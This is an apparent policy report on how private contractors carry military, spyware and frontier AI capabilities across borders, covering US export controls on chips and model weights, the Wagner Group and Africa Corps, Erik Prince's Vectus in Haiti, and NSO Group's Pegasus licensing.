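# Private contractors and the spread of frontier AI capabilities across borders

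## What private contractors do and what they can carry across borders

Private contractors are firms that build, run or deliver military, intelligence and computing capabilities for customers. Some of what they handle crosses borders outside the control of the states involved. This section covers how that happens and what it means for frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time.

A capability moves through the contractor channel when a private firm or its staff carry it across a border and the firm's home state did not decide on the transfer, did not know about it or did not want it. Hired soldiers and phone-hacking software posed this problem for governments long before AI did. These older trades are worth studying because they have left a record of licences, prosecutions and sanctions, while the record for AI goes back barely two years.

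### The firms

Private military and security companies, loosely called mercenary firms, sell armed or security services to states, companies and organisations. There is no settled definition of the category. *Hidden Costs* (Picard and Goodman, 2022), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, counted private firms under contract "to use, possess, direct, train, or enable lethal force or coercive cyber capabilities" in or around unstable places. The Montreux Document, a non-binding 2008 agreement that grew out of a Swiss and Red Cross initiative, has a narrower list: armed guarding, the upkeep and operation of weapons, prisoner detention, and advice to or training of local forces. It leaves out cybersecurity and some intelligence work. A company that breaks into phones for a foreign government therefore fits the definition in *Hidden Costs* but is not covered by the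 Montreux Document, the best-known international text on such companies.

The business is large, though the figures are uncertain. Picard and Goodman cite an estimate of nearly $224 billion in worldwide sales in 2020, up from about $100 billion in 2003. They also cite an interview in which a former US Defense Department official described an internal study that found only 10 to 20 percent of American firms' contracts were with the US government or its NATO allies. If that share is roughly right, the home state has no contract to enforce in most of these deals.

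Spyware vendors sell governments tools for secretly reading phones and computers. Defence contractors develop weapons, aircraft and secret software, mostly for their own state, so they employ people who know classified information. System integrators, such as the American company Palantir, combine other makers' models, software, data and hardware into a working system for a customer. An integrator can therefore supply a model to users the model's maker has never dealt with.

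Intermediaries are the brokers and resellers between the maker of a capability and its user. American arms rules cover only some of them. According to Picard and Goodman, an American needs State Department approval to broker a foreign firm's military services to a foreign government, but not to broker services that originate in the United States.

Outsourced staff work inside a customer's operations while another firm employs them. They are hard to track because contractors hire subcontractors, who hire others in turn. A lead contractor bidding for Defense Department work must name only its first tier of subcontractors. Picard and Goodman cite a government audit in which 12 percent of the department's private security guards came from companies without the proper certification.

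### What can travel

For control, a contractor's classification matters less than what it carries across borders. Much depends on whether a recipient can copy the item for free and whether its maker can cut off access later.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in practice as a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost and run it without the maker, who has no way to recall it. The main remaining obstacle is the large amount of hardware needed to run a frontier model.

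With hosted access, the customer uses the model over the internet while the weights stay on the maker's or a cloud provider's computers, so the customer cannot copy them. The maker can close the account the same day if it knows who is really using it, but a contractor who lends out a login hides this from the maker. A customer can also save the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation, and closing the account does not undo it.

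Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, needed to train and run a model. Chips cannot be copied for free. A seller that has shipped chips abroad usually cannot switch them off, though it can refuse repairs and replacements. A data centre that rents out its chips can end the rental, and its customers can use the chips without any hardware entering their country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports with both civil and military uses, responded by announcing a rule against buyers who use data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026).

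Finished tools are working software, such as a complete spyware system or a single exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break in. A bare exploit is easy to copy, and its seller cannot recall it. But the most valuable exploits rely on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and every copy loses most of its value once the maker finds and fixes the flaw. A vendor that runs the tool on its own servers, or supplies the new exploits it depends on, can still cut a customer off.

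People carry tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by working with others rather than from documents. Passing it on is slow and labor-intensive because each learner needs a teacher's time. Even if an employer dismisses an engineer or a state prosecutes one, the people the engineer trained keep what they learned.

Contractors often sell tools, support and expertise together, and the mix affects how much control remains after the sale. A government that has a copy of a hacking tool but relies on the vendor for updates and training is easier to cut off than one that has hired the people who wrote it.

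### How a state holds a contractor

A state has the most control over a contractor when it owns the firm or gives it orders. That control belongs to the owner, which may not be the state whose people and skills the firm uses. Picard and Goodman studied Knowledge Point, part of the Emirati arms group EDGE, and concluded that a former American officer on its staff had likely played a role in Emirati combat operations in Yemen. The United States was trying to stay out of that conflict at the time.

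A contract gives the paying state a say over vetting, conduct and staff. The United States tightened its terms after guards from the security firm Blackwater shot many unarmed civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad, in 2007. Congress then required common standards for training and vetting, a register of contractors' personnel, and the reporting of incidents in combat zones. These terms depend on staff to enforce them, but between 2017 and 2020, according to Picard and Goodman, the Defense Department cut its main policy office for security contractors in combat zones to two civilian employees, with contractors to support them. A contract also governs only the work done under it, so the contracting officer has no control over what the same firm sells to another government.

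When a state neither owns a contractor nor buys from it, its remaining means of control is the export licence, which lets it decide before a sale which goods or services may go to which user. But the state makes that decision only once, while the service may run for years. Picard and Goodman found that an applicant for a licence to provide military services did not have to disclose its subcontractors unless they would directly use technology on the arms list. They also found no evidence that the State Department used Blue Lantern, its programme for checking foreign buyers, for services as it does for weapons.

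### The basic terms of export control

American law divides exports mainly between two sets of rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms and military services. The department said in the Federal Register (2025) that its arms list is for things that give a critical military or intelligence advantage and for weapons with an inherently military function. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civil and military uses and anything else that no other department controls exclusively (Federal Register, 2026). Items can move from one set of rules to the other. In July 2026, the government issued a rule to finish moving certain gun silencers from the ITAR to the EAR, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

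Defense services matter most for mercenary firms. The definition in *Defense service*, from the US government's online regulations (eCFR), includes helping foreigners to design, build, repair or use anything on the arms list, giving them controlled technical data, and training foreign forces, formally or informally. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns faculty that training a foreign military unit counts even if it uses only public information. The trade journal WorldECR (2020) reported State Department guidance that Americans also need authorisation to provide these services abroad.

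BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines the main terms on the civil side. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, so a firm in Ohio exports when it posts a sensor to a customer in Norway, and also when it emails the customer the design. A re-export happens when the Norwegian customer sends the American sensor on to Brazil. American rules can still apply to that sale, even though no American takes part in it. In February 2026, for example, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports, according to Miller & Chevalier. After the US added one customer to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need special licences, the companies had moved assembly to South Korea and treated the machines as foreign-made.

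A deemed export takes place without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, BIS treats that as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from the national laboratory at Stanford, lists reading plans, talking and hands-on training among the ways it can happen. The rule covers technology and source code, but not the compiled code that a computer runs. Under a related rule, an administrator who knowingly gives a foreigner the login to a server that holds controlled designs needs the same kind of authorisation as to hand over the designs themselves. People disagree about whether a foreign customer who only puts questions to a hosted model receives an export at all, and the question comes up again with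 the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on who will use an item or for what. Ordinary American batteries are not on any control list, but under BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* a seller needs a licence if it knows that they are for the Russian army. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, as exporters call it, saying that a particular export now needs a licence. A seller that already knows about a restricted use or user needs a licence even if BIS has not sent a letter.

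The November 2026 rule on rented computing works the same way. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get a licence then.

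### Four meanings of "outside state control"

People use the phrase for situations that have little in common. Sometimes the state allows the transfer and denies it, keeping control while avoiding responsibility. The usual example is Russia, which for years denied its ties to the Wagner Group, a mercenary firm that later turned on it. Other states face the same temptation. In 2002 the American congresswoman Jan Schakowsky asked whether Washington was outsourcing military work "in order to avoid public scrutiny, controversy, or embarrassment". Outsiders can seldom prove such an arrangement, and states come under suspicion whether or not they gave any order. Picard and Goodman note, for example, that Venezuela's government reportedly accused the United States of supporting an American firm that had allegedly tried to topple its president.

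In other cases the state licenses the transfer and then loses track of it. In 2017, by the same account, an American company gave combat training to Saudi operatives who later murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Military training requires a State Department licence, but a licence does not show how trainees later use their skills. Legislators are also unlikely to spot problems, because the department's annual report to Congress, as Picard and Goodman describe it, combines military services, licensed manufacturing and overseas warehousing into one sum for each country.

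A state may also forbid a transfer and find that a company has made it anyway. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know. The company pleaded guilty in 2025 and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures, according to Miller & Chevalier. Other forbidden transfers involve no disguise. The German engineering group Bosch paid about $36 million in a case over sensors and software for the Chinese company Huawei, and BIS traced the violations partly to a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule. Better detection helps more against false names than against misreadings of the law.

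Finally, the state may have no rule that covers the work. In 2022 Picard and Goodman found no American law that required every American to get approval before fighting in a foreign war. Firms could also train foreign police, guard foreign officials and provide intelligence services to most countries without a licence, unless the work involved controlled technology or classified information. Two departments tried to narrow the gap in July 2024. The State Department (2024) reviewed its definition of military services to find activities that gave a critical military or intelligence advantage but that the ITAR did not cover. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) contained a similar proposal on Americans' support for foreign military and intelligence users. Two years later the State Department had not changed its definition.

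Some gaps in export controls are deliberate. In September 2025, BIS published a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms in which they own half or more, then suspended it within weeks during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary does not face the same restrictions just because of who owns it.

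The rules on model weights have followed a similar path. In January 2025 BIS created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose makers do not release the weights. It never enforced the control, and the rule of November 2026 deleted the list entry, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The EAR does not cover published software, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Some restrictions still apply to closed weights, because BIS also applies end-use controls to unlisted items. But a contractor carrying closed weights to an ordinary commercial customer in a friendly country now appears to need no export licence, unless BIS has told the firm that it does.

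## Wagner Group: a mercenary firm that turned on its own state

The Wagner Group took shape in 2014, when Russia was supporting separatists in eastern Ukraine and denying that its troops were there. Russian law bans mercenary work, so the company did not officially exist, which made it easy for the state to disown its men. Dmitry Utkin, a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, commanded its fighters. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who had grown rich on state catering contracts, founded and funded the group, and in 2023 he sent an armed column towards Moscow.

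### How the Russian state supplied Wagner and denied it

The Kremlin refused to admit any connection with Wagner while the group worked in Syria, Venezuela and six African countries. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, calls this a policy of deliberate ambiguity. Prigozhin sued journalists who tied him to the group, then announced in September 2022 that he had founded it.

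Despite its denials, the Russian state supported Wagner. According to RAND's *Russian Private Military Companies May Become a Security Threat to Their Hosts* (2026), Wagner relied on the Kremlin's diplomatic and military support to gain a foothold in Africa. *Putin's New Frontier* (Notte, 2025), a study for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that the Russian defence ministry negotiated the first terms of Wagner's deployment to Mali. In June 2023 President Putin admitted that the state had fully funded Wagner, at a cost of about 86 billion roubles (roughly $1 billion) in the year to May 2023.

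The ministry supplied Wagner with money, aircraft and ammunition, but its control over the company was limited because the army could not easily do without Wagner, which was by then fighting some of the hardest battles of the war in Ukraine. When Prigozhin thought the ministry was withholding shells from his men at Bakhmut, he attacked its leaders by name in online videos.

### What Wagner took to four countries

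The strongest evidence of advanced weapons comes from Libya, where Wagner fought for Khalifa Haftar, the general whose Libyan National Army holds the east of the country. In July 2020, US Africa Command published images of Russian equipment there, including the SA-22, a vehicle that carries anti-aircraft missiles and guns. The command said that Russian cargo planes were supplying Wagner, but it did not specify whether Russia, Wagner or their proxies operated the SA-22s.

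Later deployments to Libya are easier to document because the defence ministry took them over. Notte cites an investigation by the research group All Eyes on Wagner and the Russian outlet Verstka that found at least 1,800 troops arrived in the first quarter of 2024, along with armoured vehicles.

In 2018, President Faustin-Archange Touadéra of the Central African Republic brought in Wagner to protect his government in exchange for gold and diamonds, according to *În interiorul ultimului bastion Wagner din Africa* (Coșlea, 2026). Wagner supplied fighters and presidential bodyguards and ran a media operation. Ephrem Yalike-Ngonzo, who worked in the media operation before becoming a whistleblower, told Notte that little changed there after Prigozhin's death. RAND judges Wagner's influence work particularly successful at spreading pro-Russian and anti-Western messages, but it does not measure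 how many people changed their minds. The Economist reported in 2024 that work on a Russian base for 10,000 troops had begun, but this widely repeated claim looks premature because Notte found the two defence ministries still discussing terms in May 2025.

Wagner reached Mali in late 2021 to support the country's military rulers, and the US State Department said Mali was paying it $10 million a month. Wagner's channels published pictures of its operations with Mi-8 helicopters. In November 2023 its men helped the Malian army retake the northern town of Kidal from Tuareg separatists.

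Wagner gave Russia deniability in Mali but mostly supplied men. The more advanced weapons arrived after it left, under the Russian state's own name. Wagner's successor there, Africa Corps, is a unit of the Russian defence ministry with around 2,500 men in the country. This year it began to use the Lancet, a drone that destroys itself when it hits its target, according to an analysis by the US-based Conflict Insights Group that Reuters reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Africa Corps Deploys New Drone in Mali as Strikes Increase* (2026). The group also found that air and drone strikes in Mali had more than doubled since April 2026, and that recorded deaths from them had risen by nearly 150 percent. In June, Africa Intelligence's *Moscow reinforces security footprint* (2026) reported that Africa Corps also intended to put a drone-jamming station at Kayes, in the west.

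The evidence on Sudan consists largely of American accusations. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned the gold miner Meroe Gold and its owner, M Invest, both of which it linked to Prigozhin. It said that M Invest had drawn up plans for President Omar al-Bashir to suppress protests. In May 2023 the Treasury accused Wagner of supplying surface-to-air missiles to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army. Prigozhin denied any part in the war. RAND later counted Sudan among the countries where Russian mercenaries were clearly present, according to an AFP report on Space War, but that does not establish whether they delivered missiles.

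### Force in exchange for mining rights

Wagner's African business relied on barter. Governments short of cash but rich in minerals received fighters, bodyguards and propaganda, and in return gave companies in Prigozhin's network the right to mine and sell gold or diamonds. The host did not have to pay the whole fee from its budget, and Moscow gained influence at little visible cost. The arrangement also gave Wagner foreign income that the Russian state did not provide and could not simply stop.

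It is unclear how much Wagner earned in Africa. At a workshop of 15 specialists that Notte convened in February 2025, several cautioned against assuming that Prigozhin's African businesses had been especially profitable, and participants broadly agreed that Africa Corps depended on the Russian state budget. Africa Confidential reports that Russia has largely failed to get the access to minerals it hoped for, because the military governments want to keep control of them. By contrast, allAfrica's *What Russia’s Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) gives a second-hand claim that Africa Corps escorts fuel convoys to Bamako, Mali's capital, in return for mining concessions and gold-refining deals. If the mines earned little, Wagner was less independent than its reputation suggested, a conclusion the sums Putin named also support.

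### The mutiny and the takeover

In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units fighting in Ukraine to sign contracts with it by 1 July. This would have ended Wagner's autonomy, and Prigozhin refused. On the night of 23 June his men crossed from Ukraine into Russia, seized the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several Russian military aircraft. He called off the march within a day, under a deal that the president of Belarus brokered.

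Five days after the mutiny, as Notte recounts, Putin met Wagner fighters and offered to let them keep serving under the group's chief of staff, Andrei Troshev, but Troshev failed to persuade them to switch. Prigozhin visited his African clients to try to keep their business. On 22 August a delegation led by the deputy defence minister, Yunus-Bek Yevkurov, and a GRU general, Andrei Averyanov, told Haftar that the ministry would now run Russia's operations in Libya. Prigozhin and Utkin died the next day when their plane crashed north of Moscow. The Kremlin denied any involvement.

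Russia then broke up Prigozhin's organisation. *Africa Corps*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes how Russia separated Wagner's military, business and information arms under the supervision of the GRU and the two main civilian intelligence services. The military arm became Africa Corps. In Syria, Wagner's men had to sign with the Defence Ministry or leave. In Mali, Wagner and Africa Corps worked side by side for almost two years, until Wagner announced its departure on 6 June 2025.

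### Did absorption restore control?

Notte concludes that Wagner's operation emerged from its reorganisation "in many ways more resilient and controllable", though perhaps less nimble and worse at making money. She describes the change as mainly bureaucratic, with many of the same men under a new name. Lechner and Eledinov similarly wrote in Responsible Statecraft that Africa Corps kept whole Wagner units, with their staff and logistics, but replaced the commanders' freedom to decide on the ground with a strict hierarchy. An analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, suggests that the Kremlin gave up some deniability for steadier influence.

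In July 2024, during the handover to Africa Corps, Tuareg separatists and fighters from JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, ambushed a Malian and Wagner force near Tinzaouaten, on the Algerian border. The researcher John Lechner blames a muddled chain of command, in which Africa Corps directed operations while Wagner's leaders were in the field. Records hacked from Russia's statistics agency list 70 Russians who died that day, according to allAfrica's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says* (2026), a Radio France Internationale interview with Lou Osbourn of All Eyes on Wagner.

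The same records cast doubt on a forecast that many analysts made in 2025, that Africa Corps would stick to training and guarding. They list 349 Russian deaths in Mali between September 2023 and September 2026, including 43 on a single day in April 2026, when JNIM and the separatists attacked across the country. Russian forces abandoned Kidal by the next morning and did not retake it, alongside Malian troops, until October. Osbourn puts the toll at more than 10 percent of the force. Her figure divides three years of deaths by the number of men in the country at one time, so the death rate among all who served there is lower. The records do support her main point that the Russians are fighting as well as training Malian troops. They also show that secrecy continued after the force gained official status, since Russia registered the deaths but published none of them.

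In the Central African Republic, the takeover stalled. Wagner's fighters there never signed contracts with the ministry, and their commander told Lechner in June 2025 that they had "leverage and arguments to stay". Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (2026) reported that in September 2026, after months of talks between Russia and the Central African government, Wagner kept its security and business contracts for now, while Africa Corps agreed to scale down. Two months later, AFP found young people in Bangui, the capital, watching football at "Moscow", a Russian-run bar (Seneweb, *En Centrafrique, le groupe Wagner investit "les moindres espaces possibles"*, 2026).

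Participants in Notte's workshop thought this exception might simply reflect Moscow's greater interest in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara that includes Mali and Niger. On that view, Wagner survives because the Kremlin tolerates it. But the ministry negotiated for months and then accepted a smaller role, which suggests that Wagner's ties to Touadéra's government had some influence. Wagner's commercial side seems to have changed least. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reports that Russia's security agencies absorbed Wagner's armed units while Prigozhin's main business schemes in the region continued as before.

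Only the Russian state regained control of the fighters. RAND warns that African governments may now find them harder to manage, since a profit-seeking firm responds to economic pressure and an arm of Russian strategy may not. The fighters have also learned how African presidents' bodyguards work and where the countries' armies are weak.

### Skills that leave a war zone, and what they suggest about AI

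Russia mainly recovered people from Wagner. Fighters need wages, transport, weapons and legal protection, all of which a state can provide or withhold. An engineer who leaves a company with a copy of a model's weights is a harder problem, because signing the engineer to a new contract does not delete the copies. The Wagner case is therefore weak evidence that a government could regain control of AI that a contractor had taken abroad.

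There is little sign that armed groups have obtained AI in this way. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examined whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the great powers make catastrophe more likely as AI improves. One route they studied is the spread of capabilities from conflict zones to terrorists. They argue that people learn from war how to use a weapon under real conditions, get round countermeasures and fit the weapon into existing tactics, which they cannot learn from online material. They found that human skill has spread by this route so far, but AI knowledge has not.

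Their main example is Mexico, where drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. In July 2025 the press reported that people with cartel links had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a force of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera. Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating. Kempkey and colleagues caution that the growth in attacks predates these reports. The jump from 5 to 107 also came before Ukraine founded the legion in 2022, so the cartels must have learned a good deal elsewhere, even if some members later trained in Ukraine.

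Russian instructors pass on the same kind of skill openly. In spring 2024 Africa Corps published pictures that appeared to show one of them teaching soldiers in Niger to fly FPV drones. Kempkey and colleagues write that AI tested in battle is also already spreading, and point to knowledge exchanged between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *From Guns for Hire to Military Doctrine* (Ronc, 2026), a study for the US Joint Special Operations University, lists AI-driven disinformation among the tools that the Kremlin now combines with military support in Africa. In these cases governments chose to use or share the technology.

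Kempkey and colleagues think it likely that skills from conflict zones will make terrorist attacks succeed more often, and highly likely as AI advances. They think it unlikely that such skills will lead to more attempts. Their ratings show how confident they are that a risk will rise, but not how much they expect it to rise. They also assume that armed groups obtain capable AI, whether from a battlefield or, more simply, by downloading an open-weight model.

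### Firms that own the drones and the data

Wagner depended on the Russian military for its heavy equipment, but some newer companies bring their own. *From Drones to Data*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a shift from contractors who supply guards and trainers to contractors who own drones, sensors and the data these collect. Its main example is Vectus Global, the latest company of Blackwater founder Erik Prince. Vectus sells drones, surveillance and logistics as a package. Prince reportedly sought partnerships with drone makers in Ukraine, where his plans included running surveillance drones, controlling their data, and helping to collect taxes and oversee mines.

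Haiti has become the test of this model. Gangs control much of the capital, and a UN-backed, Kenyan-led police mission arrived late and understaffed, according to *Haiti's Vectus Gamble*, an article in a University of Miami law review. The prime minister set up a task force outside the regular police and hired Vectus to support it. Coto (2025), of the Associated Press, reported a one-year deal and plans to send nearly 200 people from various countries. A person close to Prince said he also hoped to help with customs, transport and revenue collection, according to The Irish Times' *A desperate Haiti turns to Erik Prince, Trump ally* (2025).

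The task force attacks the gangs with small drones that carry explosives. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports a rights group's count of 141 strikes and at least 1,243 deaths between March 2025 and January 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that some of the dead, including children, had no connection with the gangs. By October 2026 there had been more than 2,000 strikes, according to CNN's *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026). Either the pace rose steeply or the rights group counted only the strikes it could confirm. In December, relatives and gang members told Il Post (*La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti*, 2026) that the campaign had killed hundreds of civilians. The gang members have an interest in saying so, but the relatives' accounts agree with the earlier findings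 that civilians were among the dead.

Prince has since moved into air defence. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Swarmer teams up with Vectus Air Defense Systems*, Vectus, launched in August 2026, will design, equip, staff and run complete defences against drones and other aircraft under multi-year contracts, using American, Ukrainian and Israeli technology. Harici reports, citing the Financial Times, that Swarmer, a Ukrainian drone software developer, owns 20 percent of Vectus and that Prince chairs Swarmer's board.

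The home state of such a company has less control over it than Russia had over Wagner, because the state does not supply the equipment from its own stores and has to rely on export licences. The technology comes from several countries, and each can refuse permission for its own part if it knows where the system is going.

### The rules for military contractors

Three sets of international rules deal with private military firms, and none would have stopped Wagner. The non-binding Montreux Document sets out what existing law requires of states that hire contractors, states where they operate and states where they are based. It also recommends good practices such as vetting and licensing. It is addressed to governments, but Russia has not joined it, and it has no body that can punish violations.

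The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which governments, companies and civil society groups set up in Geneva in 2013, deals with the companies directly. Members accept a code on the use of force and the treatment of detainees, and the association certifies them, monitors their work and hears complaints. Its heaviest penalty is expulsion, so the code has most effect where a customer insists on membership, as the US State Department has done for its large guarding contracts. A company whose clients do not ask for certification can ignore it.

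The International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries, a binding UN treaty from 1989, requires states that join to make mercenary activity a crime. Fewer than a quarter of UN members have joined, including none of the Security Council's five permanent members. The treaty's definition is also narrow. In an armed conflict, a mercenary must be hired specifically to fight, mainly for private gain and for much more than local soldiers of similar rank earn. The person must also be neither a citizen nor a resident of a country in the conflict, must not belong to its armed forces and must not be on official military duty for another state. Most Wagner fighters in Ukraine fell outside the definition because they were citizens of Russia, a party to the war. Africa Corps soldiers fall outside it because their own government sends them. An instructor or a software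 engineer does too, unless recruited to fight.

The UN also has a working group of independent experts on mercenaries, which can investigate and report but cannot impose penalties. Governments have been negotiating a separate instrument for private military and security companies since 2010.

RUSI criticizes the Montreux Document and ICoCA for being "built around physical security". Neither deals directly with hacking, trade in drone data, training models on battlefield data, or AI-assisted targeting. European governments have begun separate talks on commercial hacking tools, which come up again with the spyware firm Intellexa. The criticism is right about data and software, but it explains less about Haiti. Explosive drones in a crowded city are physical force, which the existing texts already cover in some depth. The problem there is that the texts rely on governments and companies to apply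 them voluntarily.

The gap in scope matters more for what a contractor keeps after a job. A firm that films thousands of strikes for one government could train a targeting model on the footage and sell the model to another. Neither the Montreux Document nor ICoCA's code was written with such a sale in mind, so the main obstacle would be whatever export rules the firm's home state applies to the data and the model.

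## NSO Group: spyware exported under government licence

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, makes Pegasus, a program for secretly reading phones. NSO has sold Pegasus under licences from Israel's defence ministry, whereas Wagner had no legal standing in Russia. NSO's record shows how much an export licence can control when the home state knows both the firm and its buyers.

### What a buyer gets

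Whoever infects a phone with Pegasus can read its messages, track its location and switch on its microphone and camera (AP, *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says*, 2026). Some versions use a zero-click attack, which infects the phone without the owner doing anything. Encrypted messaging apps give no protection, because Pegasus reads messages on the phone itself, where they appear in plain text.

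NSO has to find or buy a new exploit whenever Apple or Google fixes the flaw behind the last one, so its customers are paying for a continuing service. According to a price list The New York Times published in 2016, NSO charged $500,000 for installation, $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, and 17 percent of the total each year for maintenance.

Israeli law requires NSO to get two licences from the defence ministry to sell Pegasus abroad, first to market it to a particular foreign buyer and then to export it. The buyer, always a government agency, promises in the contract to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime. NSO then sets up equipment for the agency and trains its staff. The Israeli government reportedly has a veto over NSO's customers (Smalley, 2026, *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware*).

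NSO has long said that it cannot see how customers use its spyware. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) quotes its spokesman Gil Lanier, who said in 2024 that clients alone operate the system and that "neither NSO nor its employees have access to the intelligence". NSO says that when someone alleges abuse, it can demand the customer's activity logs and shut down the system if the customer refuses. On this account, the company learns about misuse only from outsiders. NSO also says that Pegasus cannot target American phone numbers, which would mean that the software itself enforces at least one limit on its use.

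### Licences as diplomacy

Saudi Arabia bought Pegasus in 2017. Smalley writes that NSO paused the contract after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, and that Israeli officials pressed the company to restart it. Researchers had found Pegasus on the phone of a Saudi dissident who was in close contact with Khashoggi. NSO denies that its technology had any part in the killing.

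The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel's defence ministry had declined to renew the licence in 2020, citing Saudi abuses. NSO could then no longer maintain the software, and the Saudi systems began to fail. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, whose office had the ministry renew the licence. Around the same time, Saudi Arabia opened its airspace to Israeli flights to the Gulf. The newspaper's account relies on unnamed officials and does not prove that the licence was traded for airspace access. By that account, the licence did work as a control, since the Saudis lost the use of the spyware until Netanyahu's office overruled the ministry.

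Estonia made a large down payment on Pegasus, but Israel then barred it from using the program against Russian numbers after a Russian official raised the matter with Israel, the same newspaper reported in 2022. Israel thus restricted how a licensed customer used the tool when its relations with Moscow were at stake, but there is no public record of a similar restriction to protect journalists.

Poland bought Pegasus in 2017, while Netanyahu was cultivating the nationalist governments of central Europe. That year a deputy justice minister, Michał Woś, and the head of the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA), Ernest Bejda, signed an agreement to move 25 million zloty to the bureau, according to declassified papers reported in TVP Info's *Afera Pegasusa odtajniono dokumenty zakupu*. The money came from a justice ministry fund for victims of crime.

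The software was later used against hundreds of people in Poland, including the head of the opposition's 2019 election campaign, according to Notes from Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026). The Law and Justice party, which governed at the time, says the Central Anticorruption Bureau used it only with court approval and against legitimate suspects.

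Other customers had already drawn similar accusations. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Mexican journalists and lawyers had been targeted with Pegasus links. In July 2021 a group of news organisations published stories based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. NSO disputed this description of the list. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37.

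### The blacklist, the lawsuit and the new owners

The United States acted first, when BIS put NSO on the Entity List on 3 November 2021, citing evidence that foreign governments had used its spyware against journalists, activists and officials. BIS said it would normally refuse licences to send NSO anything covered by American export rules, including computers and software. The listing restricts what NSO can buy but does not directly affect its sales to other governments. Unlike a Treasury sanction, it does not freeze NSO's money or forbid Americans to buy from it.

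The listing still hurt the company, partly because lenders and buyers read it as a warning. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris ended talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. According to AP, the restriction was still in place in October 2026, although NSO had lobbied to have it removed.

Israel tightened its own rules within weeks. The business newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could export cyber tools from 102 to 37. The shorter list it published did not include Saudi Arabia, Poland, Hungary or Serbia. In December 2021 the ministry also began to require buyers to sign a declaration that they would use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime. By then, some of NSO's competitors had set up outside Israel, where its licensing rules do not apply.

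Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in California in October 2019, alleging that NSO had used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to attack about 1,400 phones. In December 2024 the judge found NSO liable under American hacking law, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and more than $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO appealed, arguing that the ban threatened its business. The ban matters more than the reduced award because it forbids a method of attack whoever the customer is.

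The case also made details of NSO's internal workings public. Citing depositions and documents, WhatsApp argued that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. According to the same court papers, NSO admitted that it had disconnected ten customers for abuse. This evidence supports the view that NSO can cut customers off and is more involved in their operations than it says.

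In October 2025 NSO confirmed that an American investment group had bought control of it for tens of millions of dollars. The film producer Robert Simonds led the group, and David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became executive chairman. NSO said that it would stay in Israel under the defence ministry's supervision. Another American investor, the private equity firm Francisco Partners, had owned most of the company between 2014 and 2019, when several of the best-known abuses took place. Unlike the earlier owners, the new ones have a reason to please the US government, because NSO's place on the Entity List limits the value of their investment.

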